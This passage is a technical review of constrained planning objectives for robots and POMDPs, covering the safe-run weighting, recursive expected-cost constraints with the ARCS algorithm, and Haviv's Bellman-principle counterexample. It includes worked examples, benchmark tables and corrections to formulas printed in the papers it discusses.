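The safe-run objective assigns each run a weight $a$ between 0 and 1 and optimises the weights together with the policy. Let $L(h)$ be the total cost of a run with history $h$, and let $\mathbf{1}_{\text{safe}}(h)$ be 1 if the run meets the safety requirement and 0 otherwise. The problem is

$$\min_{\pi,\,a}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[a(h)\,L(h)\big]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[a(h)\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{safe}}(h)\big]\ge\alpha$$

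where $\alpha$ is the required probability of success. If every weight is 1, this is the usual problem. When the weights are free, a failed run should get a weight of 0, because it adds to the cost and contributes nothing towards the requirement. The cost of failed runs therefore drops out.

The weight appears in both the cost and the constraint, so the planner can't set all the weights to zero. It has to keep enough successful runs to make up a share $\alpha$ of all runs.

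Because the planner is free to choose the weights, it can remove a high-cost run from the sum and still let it succeed. If the weights were fixed at 1 for every successful run and 0 for every failed one, the planner could remove the run only by making it fail, which is the incentive described in the last section. In the earlier example, half of the runs cost 1 to finish, the other half cost 10, and the requirement is 50%. The planner gives the low-cost runs a weight of 1 and the high-cost runs a weight of 0, for a total of 0.5. Failing on purpose in the high-cost runs gives the same total, so it no longer has an advantage.

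In the example with the two delivery routes, the new objective changes which plan is best. Taking the long route in 60% of runs and staying at the start in the others still scores 10.2. Taking the short route in 80% of runs and the long one in 20% now scores

$$0.8\times 0.5\times 12+0.2\times 17=8.2$$

because the crashes no longer count. Nobody stays at the start, and a successful delivery uses 13.7 units on average instead of 17. The actual battery use over all runs, crashes included, rises from 10.2 to 11.

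The objective can also be read as minimising the average cost of the lowest-cost successful runs that together make up a share $\alpha$ of all runs. The share is fixed, so adding the same constant to the cost of every run doesn't change the best policy, provided that no cost becomes negative. This avoids a problem from the one-step section, where turning a reward into a cost could make failing early look attractive.

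### Deciding at the end which runs count

The weight depends on the whole run, which makes the problem unsuitable for dynamic programming as it stands. Schmid and colleagues solve this with three additions to the MDP:

- The final state shows whether the run was safe, through a safety flag or an unsafe state that the run can't leave.
- The state also includes the running cost $c_k$, which starts at 0 and grows by the cost of each step. At the end it shows what the run has cost.
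- After the last step, the planner makes one more decision, $u_N$. It keeps the run with $u_N=1$ or drops it with $u_N=0$, and may decide at random.

The final decision takes the place of the weight. Nothing is charged during the run. At the end, a kept run is charged its full cost and, if it was safe, counts towards the requirement. With a multiplier $\lambda$ on the requirement, the total to minimise is

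$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_N L\big]+\lambda\Big(\alpha-\mathbb{E}\big[u_N\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{safe}}\big]\Big)=\lambda\alpha+\mathbb{E}\Big[u_N\big(L-\lambda\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{safe}}\big)\Big]$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on any decision. Keeping a run lowers the total only if the last bracket is negative, so the rule is to keep a run if it is safe and costs less than $\lambda$. Keeping a safe run that costs exactly $\lambda$ doesn't change the total.

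The paper prints a slightly different rule, which keeps a safe run only if its cost is below $\lambda(1-\alpha)$. The difference comes from an intermediate formula in which the weight also multiplies $\alpha$. That formula belongs to another constraint, which requires only that a share $\alpha$ of the kept runs be safe. A planner could satisfy that constraint at no cost by keeping no runs. The paper's own results also contradict the printed rule. In one test with $\lambda=20$, successful runs cost 16.99 on average. That is below 20, but with $\alpha=0.6$ the printed rule would drop every run that costs 8 or more. The equation that Schmid and colleagues give for their solver has $\alpha$ in the right place, so the slip should not affect the experiments.

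Dynamic programming can now work backwards from the keep-or-drop decision. Let $V_k(x,c)$ be the best achievable value from position $x$ at step $k$ with running cost $c$, leaving out the constant $\lambda\alpha$. At the end,

$$V_N(x,c)=\begin{cases}\min\{0,\ c+\ell_N(x)-\lambda\} & \text{if the run is safe}\\ 0 & \text{if it has failed}\end{cases}$$

where $\ell_N$ is any cost charged at the final position. At every earlier step,

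$$V_k(x,c)=\min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}\big[V_{k+1}(x',\,c+\ell_k(x,u))\big]$$

where $u$ is the action, $\ell_k$ its cost and $x'$ the next position. With $\lambda=18$, for example, a robot that delivers after using 14 units ends with a value of −4. A robot that stays at the start, crashes, or delivers after using 20 units ends with a value of 0. Lower is better, so a failed run can never have a better value than a successful one. If the robot has any chance of delivering for less than $\lambda$, trying is strictly better than giving up.

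The search for $\lambda$ then works as it does for the usual problem. Schmid and colleagues prove that an optimal policy exists on the extended state and that any such policy also solves the original weighted problem. The proof assumes that some policy meets the requirement, that costs are non-negative and continuous, and that small changes in state or action don't cause jumps in the transition probabilities. It also assumes that the set of actions is closed and bounded and that the safe set is closed.

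Schmid and colleagues tried four values of $\lambda$ on a map with a slit to see how $\lambda$ affects the route. The robot could take a shortcut through the slit, where it often crashed, or go the long way round.

| Multiplier $\lambda$ | Successful runs | Average cost of a successful run |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 46% | 12.41 |
| 16 | 47% | 12.63 |
| 18 | 64% | 14.61 |
| 20 | 96% | 16.99 |

With a multiplier of 14, the robot went through the slit, and with 20 it went around. Under the new objective, a lower multiplier leads to riskier but cheaper deliveries, a trade-off that was missing under the usual objective.

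### What changed on the four maps

For the main comparison, Schmid and colleagues adjusted $\lambda$ until about 60% of runs succeeded under each objective. They also used reinforcement learning to train a policy for the safe-run objective. Each cell in the table gives the average cost of all runs, failed runs and successful runs, in that order.

| Map | Usual objective | Safe-run objective | Safe-run objective, learned policy |
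|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 9.84 / 0.96 / 16.38 | 12.53 / 6.85 / 16.23 | 12.49 / 7.77 / 15.30 |
| Simple with slit | 9.46 / 0.68 / 16.23 | 11.39 / 6.75 / 14.31 | 14.62 / 11.67 / 16.30 |
| Zigzag | 8.47 / 0.72 / 13.30 | 10.16 / 6.83 / 12.63 | 12.15 / 8.26 / 14.45 |
| Balls | 5.85 / 0.73 / 9.21 | 5.93 / 4.10 / 7.04 | 7.93 / 5.28 / 9.31 |

The clearest change is in the cost of failed runs, which rose from under 1 to between 4.10 and 6.85 in the second column. These robots were trying to deliver, and Schmid and colleagues describe their failures as "collateral damage" from risky manoeuvres close to obstacles.

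Successful runs became cheaper on all four maps, but by very different amounts. The saving was 24% on the Balls map, 12% on the map with the slit and 5% on the Zigzag map. On the Simple map it was less than 1%, too little to count as evidence of anything. The learned policy did better there by almost a full unit, so the grid used for dynamic programming must have missed the true optimum by more than the difference between the two objectives. (The paper's opening illustration gives 21.8 for the usual objective and 19.7 for the new one. These figures match none of the four maps but point the same way.)

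The average over all runs rose on every map, from 9.84 to 12.53 on the first and by only about 1% on the last. This had to happen if both policies were optimal and equally successful, because the usual objective minimises that average. The increase comes from the battery charge used by robots that set off and failed.

The averages can also be used to check the success rates, since the overall average is a mixture of the other two. They imply success rates of 56% to 62% for the policies from dynamic programming, which is close enough to 60% for a fair comparison. The implied rates for the learned policies are 63% to 66%, so part of their extra cost came from making more deliveries.

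### The learned policy

This objective was hard to optimize with reinforcement learning because the only reward comes at the end, and only if the robot has reached the target. Schmid and colleagues therefore trained the policy in three stages. They first set $\lambda$ high and started the robot at random places on the map, so that it learned to reach the target from anywhere. They then trained it from the real starting point. In the last stage, they adjusted $\lambda$ until the success rate was close to 60%.

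The robot with the learned policy didn't give up either, but on three of the four maps its successful runs had slightly higher costs than those under the usual objective. On the map with the slit, it never learned to use the slit. Schmid and colleagues suspect that the training order caused this, because a policy that starts out as safe as possible may settle on a cautious route and never find the shortcut. They didn't train a policy for the usual objective with the same method, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the learning rather than the objective.

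### Computing time and the grid

The running cost makes the problem much larger. Schmid and colleagues divided the map into 50 by 50 cells and the cost into 225 levels, which gives 562,500 combinations at every step. The usual problem needs only a yes/no flag besides the position. Solving the larger problem for one value of $\lambda$ took 80 to 110 seconds on a desktop computer, so a search over 20 values would take about half an hour. Training took 91 to 132 minutes.

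For a two-dimensional robot, dynamic programming is faster and gives better results. But each additional coordinate with 50 cells multiplies the number of combinations by 50, so a third would bring the total to 28 million. Reinforcement learning doesn't need a grid and has worked on far larger problems.

Other methods avoid the grid for related problems. Cordiano and colleagues train a function in advance to approximate the values that dynamic programming would compute, which leaves little to calculate while the system operates. They still count the cost of every run, but the running cost could in principle be another input to such a function. *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026) uses dynamic programming to generate a path and a second controller to follow it, and tests this combination on a simulated quadcopter.

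A grid also introduces errors. The 2024 linear-programming paper used a coarse 11-by-11 grid, and its policies met their limits exactly on the grid but not in the continuous simulation. A policy designed for 90% safety achieved about 86%, and one designed for 60% achieved about 56%.

The 2026 paper has a theorem that limits this loss. If a policy meets the requirement $\alpha$ on the grid, its safety on the real system is at least

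$$\alpha-N\,h_x\,M_x\,\bar\mu\,\Delta_x$$

Here $N$ is the number of steps, $M_x$ the number of cells, $\bar\mu$ the area of the largest cell and $\Delta_x$ the largest distance across a cell. The constant $h_x$ measures how strongly the probability density of the next position depends on the current one. On a regular grid, $M_x\bar\mu$ is roughly the area of the safe region and doesn't change when the cells get smaller, so the possible loss shrinks in proportion to the cell size. A designer can aim for a slightly higher $\alpha$ on the grid to be sure of the required value in reality.

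For the delivery robot, the theorem gives no usable guarantee. The task has 15 steps, and each cell is 0.2 units wide, or 0.28 across the diagonal. The position noise in the experiment implies an $h_x$ of at least 24. Even if obstacles covered half of the map, the possible loss would be about 5,000, and a loss of 0.6 is enough to reduce the 60% to zero. Reducing the possible loss to 0.01 would require cells about 500,000 times narrower. The theorem shows that a fine enough grid works, but for this robot the evidence that the policies reach 60% comes from the simulations.

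### Ties between safer and less safe policies

The safe-run objective removes the reason to fail, but it doesn't always supply a reason to succeed. In the one-step problem, where giving up is free and always fails, trying costs 1 and succeeds half the time, and the requirement is 25%, two very different policies are optimal:

- The agent always tries. Half of the runs succeed, and the planner keeps half of the successes, which gives a weighted cost of $0.5\times 0.5\times 1=0.25$.
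- The agent tries half the time. A quarter of the runs succeed, and the planner keeps them all, which also gives 0.25.

The first policy, which always tries, is twice as safe as the second. Only the second is optimal under the usual objective, but both are optimal under the changed one.

Schmid and colleagues noticed the tie and proposed a second optimisation to pick the safest of the optimal policies. If $c^\star$ is the best weighted cost from the first problem, the second problem is

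$$\max_{\pi,\,u_N}\ \mathbb{E}\big[u_N\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{safe}}\big]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[u_N L\big]=c^\star$$

As printed, this does not break the tie. It maximises the share of runs that are safe and kept, but the aim is to maximise the share that are safe, kept or not. Let $p$ be the probability of trying in the one-step problem and $w$ the share of successes that the planner keeps. Then both expressions in the second problem equal $pw/2$. The constraint fixes the cost at 0.25, so the quantity to maximise is also 0.25. Always trying and keeping half gives this value, and so does trying half the time and keeping everything. The paper's appendix uses the same expression, so this is more than a misprint in one formula.

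The failure extends beyond the small example. Suppose some policy had the optimal cost $c^\star$ but kept more safe runs than the required share $\alpha$. The planner could then reduce all the weights a little and still meet the requirement at a lower cost. But $c^\star$ is already the lowest possible cost, so no such policy can exist unless $c^\star$ is zero. When $c^\star$ is positive, the maximum in the second problem is $\alpha$, and every optimal solution of the first problem reaches it.

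The repair is to maximise actual safety and keep both conditions from the first problem:

$$\max_{\pi,\,u_N}\ \mathbb{P}_\pi(\text{safe})\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[u_N L\big]\le c^\star,\quad \mathbb{E}\big[u_N\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{safe}}\big]\ge\alpha$$

In the one-step problem, actual safety is $p/2$, so this version selects the policy with 50% safety, which tries every time and keeps half of the successes. The paper's proof that an optimal policy exists still applies, because the new problem has the same kinds of objective and constraints. A simpler approximation is to add a tiny reward for every success, whether or not the planner keeps the run.

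Schmid and colleagues found no measurable ambiguity in tasks with more than a few steps. Random disturbances usually leave a small chance of success at low cost, even from a bad position, which is enough to make one action better than the others.

Their explanation doesn't cover every situation. The running cost never goes down, so once it reaches $\lambda$, the planner will discard the run whatever happens next. With $\lambda=18$, a robot that has used 18 units and still has a few steps left can carry on to the target, stop, or drive into a wall. The objective treats all three alike, so the robot's behavior depends on how the software breaks ties. The tiny reward for success would settle this case too.

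Neither repair discourages further damage after a run has failed. If the robot mower flattens the first bed, its run is lost and the cost no longer counts. Driving through the second bed then scores the same as going round it. This is an improvement on the usual objective, under which driving through scores better, but the designer would still need another rule for failed runs, such as flattening as few beds as possible.

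### Gambling for a cheap success

The objective can also favour very risky actions. Suppose $\lambda$ is 18 and a robot has used 1 unit so far. It can make a certain delivery using 16 more units, or take a shortcut that uses 1 more unit and succeeds one time in ten. The certain delivery has a value of $17-18=-1$, and the shortcut has a value of $0.1\times(2-18)=-1.6$. The robot takes the shortcut because its value is lower.

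This isn't a deliberate violation in the earlier sense, because the robot gains nothing from the crash and does better when the shortcut works, though a bystander may not see much difference. The overall requirement still limits how often the robot can do this, since the solver raises $\lambda$ if too many runs fail. At $\lambda=20$ the robot would already choose the certain delivery.

Dropping high-cost successes can also give a better score to a policy with a much higher average cost. Suppose that one policy always delivers at a cost of 5. Another also always delivers, but costs 4 in 60% of runs and 1,000 in the rest. With a requirement of 60%, the planner counts only the lowest-cost 60% of each policy's runs, so the first scores $0.6\times 5=3$ and the second $0.6\times 4=2.4$. The planner therefore chooses the second policy, although its true average cost is 402.4.

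In the experiment, the robot's speed limit and 15-step deadline prevent anything so extreme because they cap the cost of each run at 45. In a task without such a cap, the designer would have to add one or set the requirement close to the achievable success rate. With a requirement of 99%, the first policy in the example scores 4.95 and the second 392.4.

### When the cost of a failed run matters

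Schmid and colleagues justify the new objective with cases like the crashed aircraft or a wrecked quadcopter, where the fuel or battery charge used in a failed run is irrelevant compared with the loss of the vehicle.

If a robot that fails can try again the next day, a delivery company might care instead about total battery use per delivery. On the Simple map, where 60% of runs succeed, each delivery uses $9.84/0.6=16.4$ units under the usual objective and $12.53/0.6\approx 20.9$ under the new one. The usual objective's policy, which leaves robots at the start, is therefore better for the company if customers don't mind waiting. On the Balls map, the two objectives are almost equal, at about 9.8 and 9.9 units per delivery.

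In the fishery model, too, failed runs earn real income, because the fish are sold whether or not the stock survives. An objective that ignores failed runs leaves out that income. The fishery's owner may still prefer such an objective because it removes the reason for crashing the stock, but not because the omitted income is irrelevant.

The reach-avoid requirement in the delivery experiment also counts a robot that never arrives and a robot that hits something as the same failure. Under the usual objective, most failed robots are still standing near the start, probably with the parcel undamaged. Under the safe-run objective, robots fail because they took risks near obstacles. If the obstacles are people or parked cars, a city would much rather have the robots that give up, but the requirement can't express that preference.

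A designer who cares whether a failed run is a missed delivery or a collision could set two limits, such as deliveries in at least 60% of runs and collisions in at most 1%. Standing still would then count only against the delivery limit. The safe-run objective could still discourage the robot from giving up, while the collision limit would stop it from replacing missed deliveries with crashes.

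## A cave rover under an expected-cost limit, and limits that hold at every step

An expected-cost constraint limits average harm, so a policy may cause more harm in some runs if it causes less in others. Qi Heng Ho and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory illustrate this in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* with a rover that has to drive through one of two tunnels in a cave. Tunnel A earns more reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and tunnel B has no rocks. Driving over rocks damages the wheels, at a cost of 10. The expected total cost of a run must not exceed 5.

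The rover can't tell for certain whether tunnel A is rocky. It has a sensor that is right 80% of the time, which makes the task a partially observed MDP (POMDP). In a POMDP, the agent acts on a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states, and updates it after each observation. A warning raises the probability of rocks in tunnel A from 0.5 to 0.8, and an all-clear lowers it to 0.2. The expected cost of tunnel A is therefore 8 after a warning and 2 after an all-clear. The two reports are equally likely, so a rover that always takes tunnel A has an average cost of

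$$0.5\times 8+0.5\times 2=5$$

Taking tunnel A whatever the sensor reports meets the limit and earns more than taking tunnel B, so it is the optimal plan. Even after a warning, the rover drives into tunnel A, which is then probably rocky, although tunnel B is free of rocks.

Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". In about half of all runs, the agent accepts an expected cost above the limit to get more reward, although it could have stayed within the limit from that point on.

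### The same plan in numbers

In a simplified version of the problem, exactly one of the two tunnels is rocky. The rover first chooses whether to take a bypass or approach the tunnels. The bypass always has a cost of 5 and a reward of 10. Approaching the tunnels has no cost, and the rover receives the sensor report on the way. Tunnel A has a reward of 12, and the other tunnel has none.

| Plan | Average reward | Average cost | Expected cost after a warning |
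|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bypass | 10 | 5 | no report |
| Approach, then always take tunnel A | 12 | 5 | 8 |
| Approach, then take tunnel A only after an all-clear | 6 | 2 | 2 |

(The paper's appendix gives the sensor's accuracy as 85%. That would change the costs of 8 and 2 to 8.5 and 1.5 but leave the average at 5.)

Always taking tunnel A has the highest reward of any plan, so the rover would do it even without a limit. The limit allows this plan, so the multiplier described earlier is zero. The delivery robot, in contrast, stayed at the start because its limit allowed it some failures.

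Tightening the limit makes the behaviour rarer but doesn't eliminate it. With a limit of 4, the best policy chooses at random between two rules. In two thirds of runs the rover takes tunnel A regardless of the signal, and in the rest it takes tunnel A only after an all-clear. The average cost is 4 and the average reward is 10. After a warning, the rover still enters tunnel A two times out of three, even though rocks are likely there.

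At the original limit of 5, the optimal plan uses no randomisation. The sensor report splits the runs into high-cost and low-cost ones, as the coin toss did in the three-state problem. Ho and colleagues therefore point out that restricting the agent to deterministic policies doesn't prevent this.

### Replanning contradicts the first plan

Robots often replan during a task because the world rarely matches the model exactly. Suppose the rover in the simplified version receives a warning and replans with the same limit of 5. It has incurred no cost so far, but tunnel A now has an expected cost of 8, so under the new plan the rover takes the other tunnel and earns no reward.

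The rover approached the tunnels because it expected to earn 12. If it replans on the way, it earns 12 only after an all-clear, for an average of 6, which is less than the 10 it would have earned by taking the bypass. If the new plan can randomise, the rover could enter tunnel A in half of the runs where it gets a warning. That would raise the average to 9, which is still less than the bypass.

Ho and colleagues measured this with CGCP, an earlier algorithm that finds near-optimal policies under an ordinary expected-cost limit. The rover's average reward was 12.00 when it followed its original plan and 6.12 when it replanned at every step.

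The contradiction is a failure of Bellman's principle of optimality, the principle that the rest of an optimal plan is also optimal for the agent's current situation, whatever has happened so far. Dynamic programming depends on this principle, because working backwards from the end makes sense only if the best action in a later situation doesn't depend on what the agent would have done in a different one. The warned rover's best action does depend on that, since Tunnel A is allowed after a warning only because the same plan costs just 2 after an all-clear.

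### Haviv's problem

Moshe Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) showed that the only optimal policy for a constrained problem can violate Bellman's principle. Chong, Miller and Adaska's *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) works through his example.

In half of the runs, the agent enters a group of states that it never leaves, where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. In the other half, it reaches a state $y$, where it chooses action $a$ or $b$. Action $a$ leads to a group of states where it earns 10 dollars per step. Action $b$ leads to a group where it earns 20 dollars per step but spends 10% of its time in bad states. The average share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%.

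If the agent chooses $b$, the average share is $0.5\times(20\%+10\%)=15\%$, which exceeds the 12.5% limit, so the agent must choose $a$ under the optimal plan. But an agent that started at $y$ with the same limit would choose $b$, since 10% is within the limit. The original plan is more cautious than the new one because bad luck in the other half of the runs uses up most of the allowance. In the rover example, good luck in the other half leaves some of the allowance unused, so the original plan is more reckless than the new one.

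Chong and colleagues show that a form of Bellman's principle survives if the limit changes along the way. For the two examples here, where no cost arises before the paths divide, the limit that applies on reaching $y$ is

$$d_y=\frac{d-\big(1-\mathbb{P}(y)\big)\,c_{\text{other}}}{\mathbb{P}(y)}$$

where $d$ is the original limit, $\mathbb{P}(y)$ the probability of reaching $y$, and $c_{\text{other}}$ the average cost in the runs that don't reach it. In Haviv's problem this gives $(0.125-0.5\times 0.2)/0.5=0.05$, so only action $a$ is allowed. For the rover after a warning it gives $(5-0.5\times 2)/0.5=8$, exactly the expected cost of tunnel A.

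Chong and colleagues use a lottery ticket to show that the adjusted limit can become absurd in rare situations. A person must keep the expected share of time spent broke before retirement to at most 30%. People who don't win live within their means and are broke 20% of the time. If the chance of winning is 1%, the formula gives winners a limit of $0.3+0.1\times 99=10.2$, or 1,020% of their time. Winners can therefore squander everything and be broke for good, whatever the size of the prize, because winning is so unlikely that what they do barely affects the average.

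### Consistency alone doesn't make the rover safer

One way to restore Bellman's principle is to treat the current limit as part of the state. A planner that uses the current limit when it replans makes the same decision as it made at the start. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) does this for problems with a limit on the average outcome at the end, and applies the method to a small dam-management problem.

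For the rover, the adjusted limit after a warning is 8. Its plan therefore stays consistent each time it replans, and it still drives into the likely rocks.

*On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* (2023) resolves Haviv's counterexample differently, by treating the constrained problem as a zero-sum game and computing the Lagrangian step by step. A fixed multiplier penalizes harm equally in every situation, so the optimal plan under that penalty doesn't change midway. But the rover's multiplier is zero, and with no penalty for harm it still takes tunnel A.

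Haviv suspected that the problem was the form of the constraint. Chong and colleagues develop this objection using a requirement from Shapiro's paper on risk-averse planning over several stages, which says that a decision should not depend on scenarios the agent already knows can't happen. After a warning, an all-clear can no longer happen, yet the constraint allows tunnel A only because of the low cost that would have followed an all-clear. The constraint has to change to meet this requirement.

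### The recursive constraint

Ho and colleagues require the original limit to hold at every history that the policy can reach. A history $h_t$ is the sequence of actions and observations before step $t$. Let $W(h_t)$ be the expected cost of the actions so far, $V_C^\pi(b_t)$ the expected cost still to come from belief $b_t$ under policy $\pi$, and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The recursive constraint is

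$$W(h_t)+\gamma^t\,V_C^\pi(b_t)\le d\qquad\text{for every reachable history } h_t$$

The ordinary constraint imposes the same condition only at $t=0$. A designer can also require the condition for only the first $k$ steps.

The constraint is easier to use as a remaining budget $d_t$, which starts at $d$ and changes with each action:

$$d_0=d,\qquad d_{t+1}=\frac{d_t-C(b_t,a_t)}{\gamma}$$

Here $C(b_t,a_t)$ is the expected cost of action $a_t$ at belief $b_t$. After every history, the expected cost from then on must be at most $d_t$.

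In the simplified problem there is no discounting and approaching the tunnels is free, so the rover still has a budget of 5 when the report arrives. It may take tunnel A after an all-clear, when the cost is 2, but not after a warning, when the cost is 8 and exceeds the budget. The best plan is now the bypass, with a reward of 10. The rover can no longer use the budget left over from lucky runs to offset the cost of unlucky ones.

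With discounting, dividing by $\gamma$ makes the remaining budget grow while the agent waits. At $\gamma=0.95$, a budget of 5 grows to more than 8 after ten steps without cost, so a warned rover can wait ten steps and then drive into tunnel A without violating the recursive constraint. Waiting reduces the discounted reward from 12 to about 7.2, but a rover with no better option would still do it. Applying the limit at every history therefore doesn't fix the earlier problem that discounting gives later harm less weight.

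### What Ho and colleagues prove

Ho and colleagues prove three results about the recursive constraint. The first, mentioned in the section on coin tosses, is that if at least one policy satisfies the constraint, some deterministic policy is optimal.

They also prove that Bellman's principle holds when the state consists of the belief and the remaining budget. A planner can find the best way to continue from those two things alone, without knowing what the policy would have done after a different observation. They show that repeated dynamic-programming updates converge to the optimal reward, provided the starting values correctly separate the situations where the constraint can still be met from those where it can't.

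All this assumes that some policy meets the constraint, which can be false even in simple cases. In Haviv's problem, half of the runs enter the group with 20% bad states whatever the agent does, so no policy can meet the 12.5% limit if it applies to that group too. Chong and colleagues suggest applying limits only to the consequences of the agent's own decisions. In Haviv's problem, the designer would then constrain only the groups that follow actions $a$ and $b$, and the agent could choose $b$.

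### How the ARCS algorithm works

The paper's algorithm, Admissibility Recursively Constrained Search (ARCS), builds a tree of possible histories. Each node contains a belief, a remaining budget, upper and lower bounds on the achievable reward and on the expected cost, and the number of steps for which the constraint is guaranteed to hold.

ARCS first computes a policy that approximately minimises cost, to use wherever the tree ends. It then repeats three steps:

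- It extends the tree from the starting belief. Half of the time it follows the most promising actions, and otherwise it chooses at random.
- It works back up the tree. At each node it picks the action with the highest guaranteed reward among those whose expected cost fits the remaining budget.
- It removes branches where even the lowest possible cost exceeds the budget, and actions that a safe alternative is certain to beat.

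The search ends when the constraint is guaranteed for all future steps and the bounds on the reward are close enough together.

The guarantee assumes the worst case for the cost-minimising policy. If that policy never costs more than $C_{\max}$ per step, its total discounted cost is at most $C_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.95$ and a remaining budget of 5, a maximum of 0.2 per step stays within the budget forever, because the total is at most 4. With a maximum of 1 per step, the guarantee covers only five steps. Because this calculation is so cautious, ARCS may search forever on some problems without confirming a policy that is in fact allowed.

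### What the benchmarks measured

Ho and colleagues compared ARCS with CGCP and several other methods. Besides the simplified cave, they used a version of the Tiger problem, in which an agent pays to listen before opening one of two doors, and RockSample, in which a rover decides which rocks to sample. They also built a larger cave problem called Tunnels. They ran each policy 1,000 times, or 100 times when it replanned. Each cell of the table gives the violation rate followed by the average reward.

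| Problem | Cost limit | CGCP | CGCP with replanning | ARCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 5 | 51%, 12.00 | 0%, 6.12 | 0%, 10.00 |
| Tiger | 3 | 75%, −1.69 | 14%, −2.98 | 0%, −5.75 |
| RockSample, 201 states | 1 | 51%, 10.43 | 78%, 1.68 | 0%, 6.52 |
| RockSample, 3,201 states | 1 | 41%, 11.98 | 18%, 9.64 | 0%, 11.77 |
| RockSample, 12,545 states | 1 | 36%, 10.78 | 20%, 11.17 | 0%, 6.61 |
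| Tunnels | 1 | 50%, 1.61 | 31%, 1.22 | 0%, 1.03 |

The violation rate is the share of runs in which the remaining budget becomes negative. Each action reduces the budget by its expected cost when the agent chose it, rather than its actual cost. If a rover enters tunnel A after an all-clear and hits a rock anyway, its cost is 10, twice the limit, but the run doesn't count as a violation. If it enters after a warning and finds no rocks, the run does count. The rate therefore measures how often the agent takes on more expected cost than the limit allows, and some runs can exceed the limit even when the rate is zero.

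CGCP met the ordinary limit, or came very close, in every case, so its violations of the recursive limit don't mean that it solved its own problem badly. They show that policies which satisfy an ordinary limit often violate a recursive one.

In the simplified cave, the recursive constraint reduces the reward from 12 to 10 without reducing average damage, which is about 5 under both plans. It only changes how the damage is distributed. A rover on the bypass always takes 5 damage, while one that goes through tunnel A takes either 0 or 10.

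In Tunnels, the constraint does reduce damage. The rover chooses among three tunnels with rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0.5, which have an 80%, 40% and 0% chance of rocks, respectively. CGCP's rover drove through the most rewarding tunnel 51% of the time even after observing that it was rocky. The rover using ARCS never entered that tunnel and chose between the other two based on its observations. Its average cost was 0.44, compared with 1.01 for CGCP's rover, and its reward was 36% lower.

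Some of the other differences in reward come from the search, not the constraint. When Ho and colleagues raised the limit to 1,000, so that it no longer mattered, ARCS matched a standard unconstrained solver on the simplified cave, Tunnels and the smallest RockSample. But even with 1,000 seconds of computing time, it reached only −1.4 on Tiger, compared with the solver's 1.93, and 15.3 on the middle RockSample, compared with 24.0. The recursive constraint therefore can't explain all of its lower reward on Tiger. ARCS is slower partly because it treats the same belief as two separate situations when the budgets differ.

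Replanning with an ordinary limit did not reliably prevent violations. It lowered the violation rate in five of the six problems but eliminated violations only in the simplified cave, where it also halved the reward. In the sixth problem, the smallest RockSample, it raised the rate from 51% to 78% and lost most of the reward.

### Limits in every state, and in every run

Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021) use nearly the same name for something else in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They want a deterministic policy that keeps the probability of failure below a threshold in every state, and their recursive constraints stop the learning process from alternating forever between two policies.

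In one example, an agent starts one step to the right of a failure state and two steps to the left of a goal. At the start, it chooses a direction and moves that way with probability 0.7, or the opposite way with probability 0.3. In the state between the start and the goal, it has no choice of direction and reaches the goal with probability 0.3 or returns to the start with probability 0.7. Every step costs 1, and the limit on the probability of failure is 0.85. An agent that always chooses left fails with probability 0.89, which is over the limit, and one that always chooses right fails with probability 0.59.

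The learning program evaluates a single move to the left by assuming that the agent will head right afterwards. This gives a failure probability of 0.82, so the move looks safe, and the program switches to always heading left. The failure probability is then 0.89, so the program switches back and the cycle repeats. Lee and colleagues break the cycle by keeping the earlier constraints in force, so an action that has failed a check stays excluded. Their full algorithm applies the checks over longer and longer horizons, starting with one step, where the failure probability doesn't depend on later decisions.

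Their example also shows a weakness of such constraints. The agent prefers to head left because runs that end in failure are shorter. With a discount factor of 0.95, the discounted cost is about 1.6 for always heading left and about 3.0 for always heading right. If the designer set the threshold at 0.9, the agent would head for the failure state in every run and still satisfy the constraint in every state. A limit that applies in every state prevents an agent from offsetting bad states with good ones, but it doesn't prevent deliberate failure that stays below the limit in each state.

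Lee and colleagues' rule is that the agent must choose the least unsafe action in states where no action is safe enough. The optimal policy in the fishery did the opposite when it gave up protecting a stock in serious danger. Ho and colleagues don't need a rule like Lee's as long as some policy satisfies their constraint, but a robot in the real world may face situations that its model left out.

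Haviv proposed a stricter remedy than either, sample-path constraints, which must hold in every run with probability one. Ross and Varadarajan (1989), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, had studied such limits on the long-run average cost and found that in many problems they allow different policies from expected-cost limits. In the lottery example, such a limit would prevent winners from squandering their money. A rover with a limit of 5 on every run could never enter tunnel A, because even after an all-clear there is a 20% chance of a cost of 10. Ho and colleagues consider this too conservative for POMDPs, where some uncertainty about the state always remains. Haviv noted that a sample-path constraint would permit no policy in his own problem.

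### A separate multiplier for each history

The remaining budget is also useful for planning under an ordinary limit. *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (Stocco, Chundi and colleagues, 2024) studies planners that simulate many possible futures while the agent operates. Such planners usually apply one multiplier, which sets the penalty for harm, to the whole search. But the best plan may be to take a risk first and then be careful, which requires a low penalty at the start and a high one later. With a single multiplier, the search tends to explore plans that are cautious throughout or risky throughout.

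Stocco and colleagues give each history its own multiplier and adjust it according to the budget remaining at that history, using almost the same update as Ho and colleagues. In a Tiger problem, this reduced the share of runs that exceeded the cost budget from 59% to 27%, but the average reward fell from −4.83 to −16.17. In a navigation task where the agent must first find its location, the share fell from 10% to 2% with little loss of reward.

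In a simulation of underground carbon storage with a budget of zero, the share rose from 80% to 90%, a difference of one run out of ten. According to the paper, a single high multiplier is enough when no harm is acceptable. These shares are based on each run's total cost, so they aren't comparable with the violation rates above.

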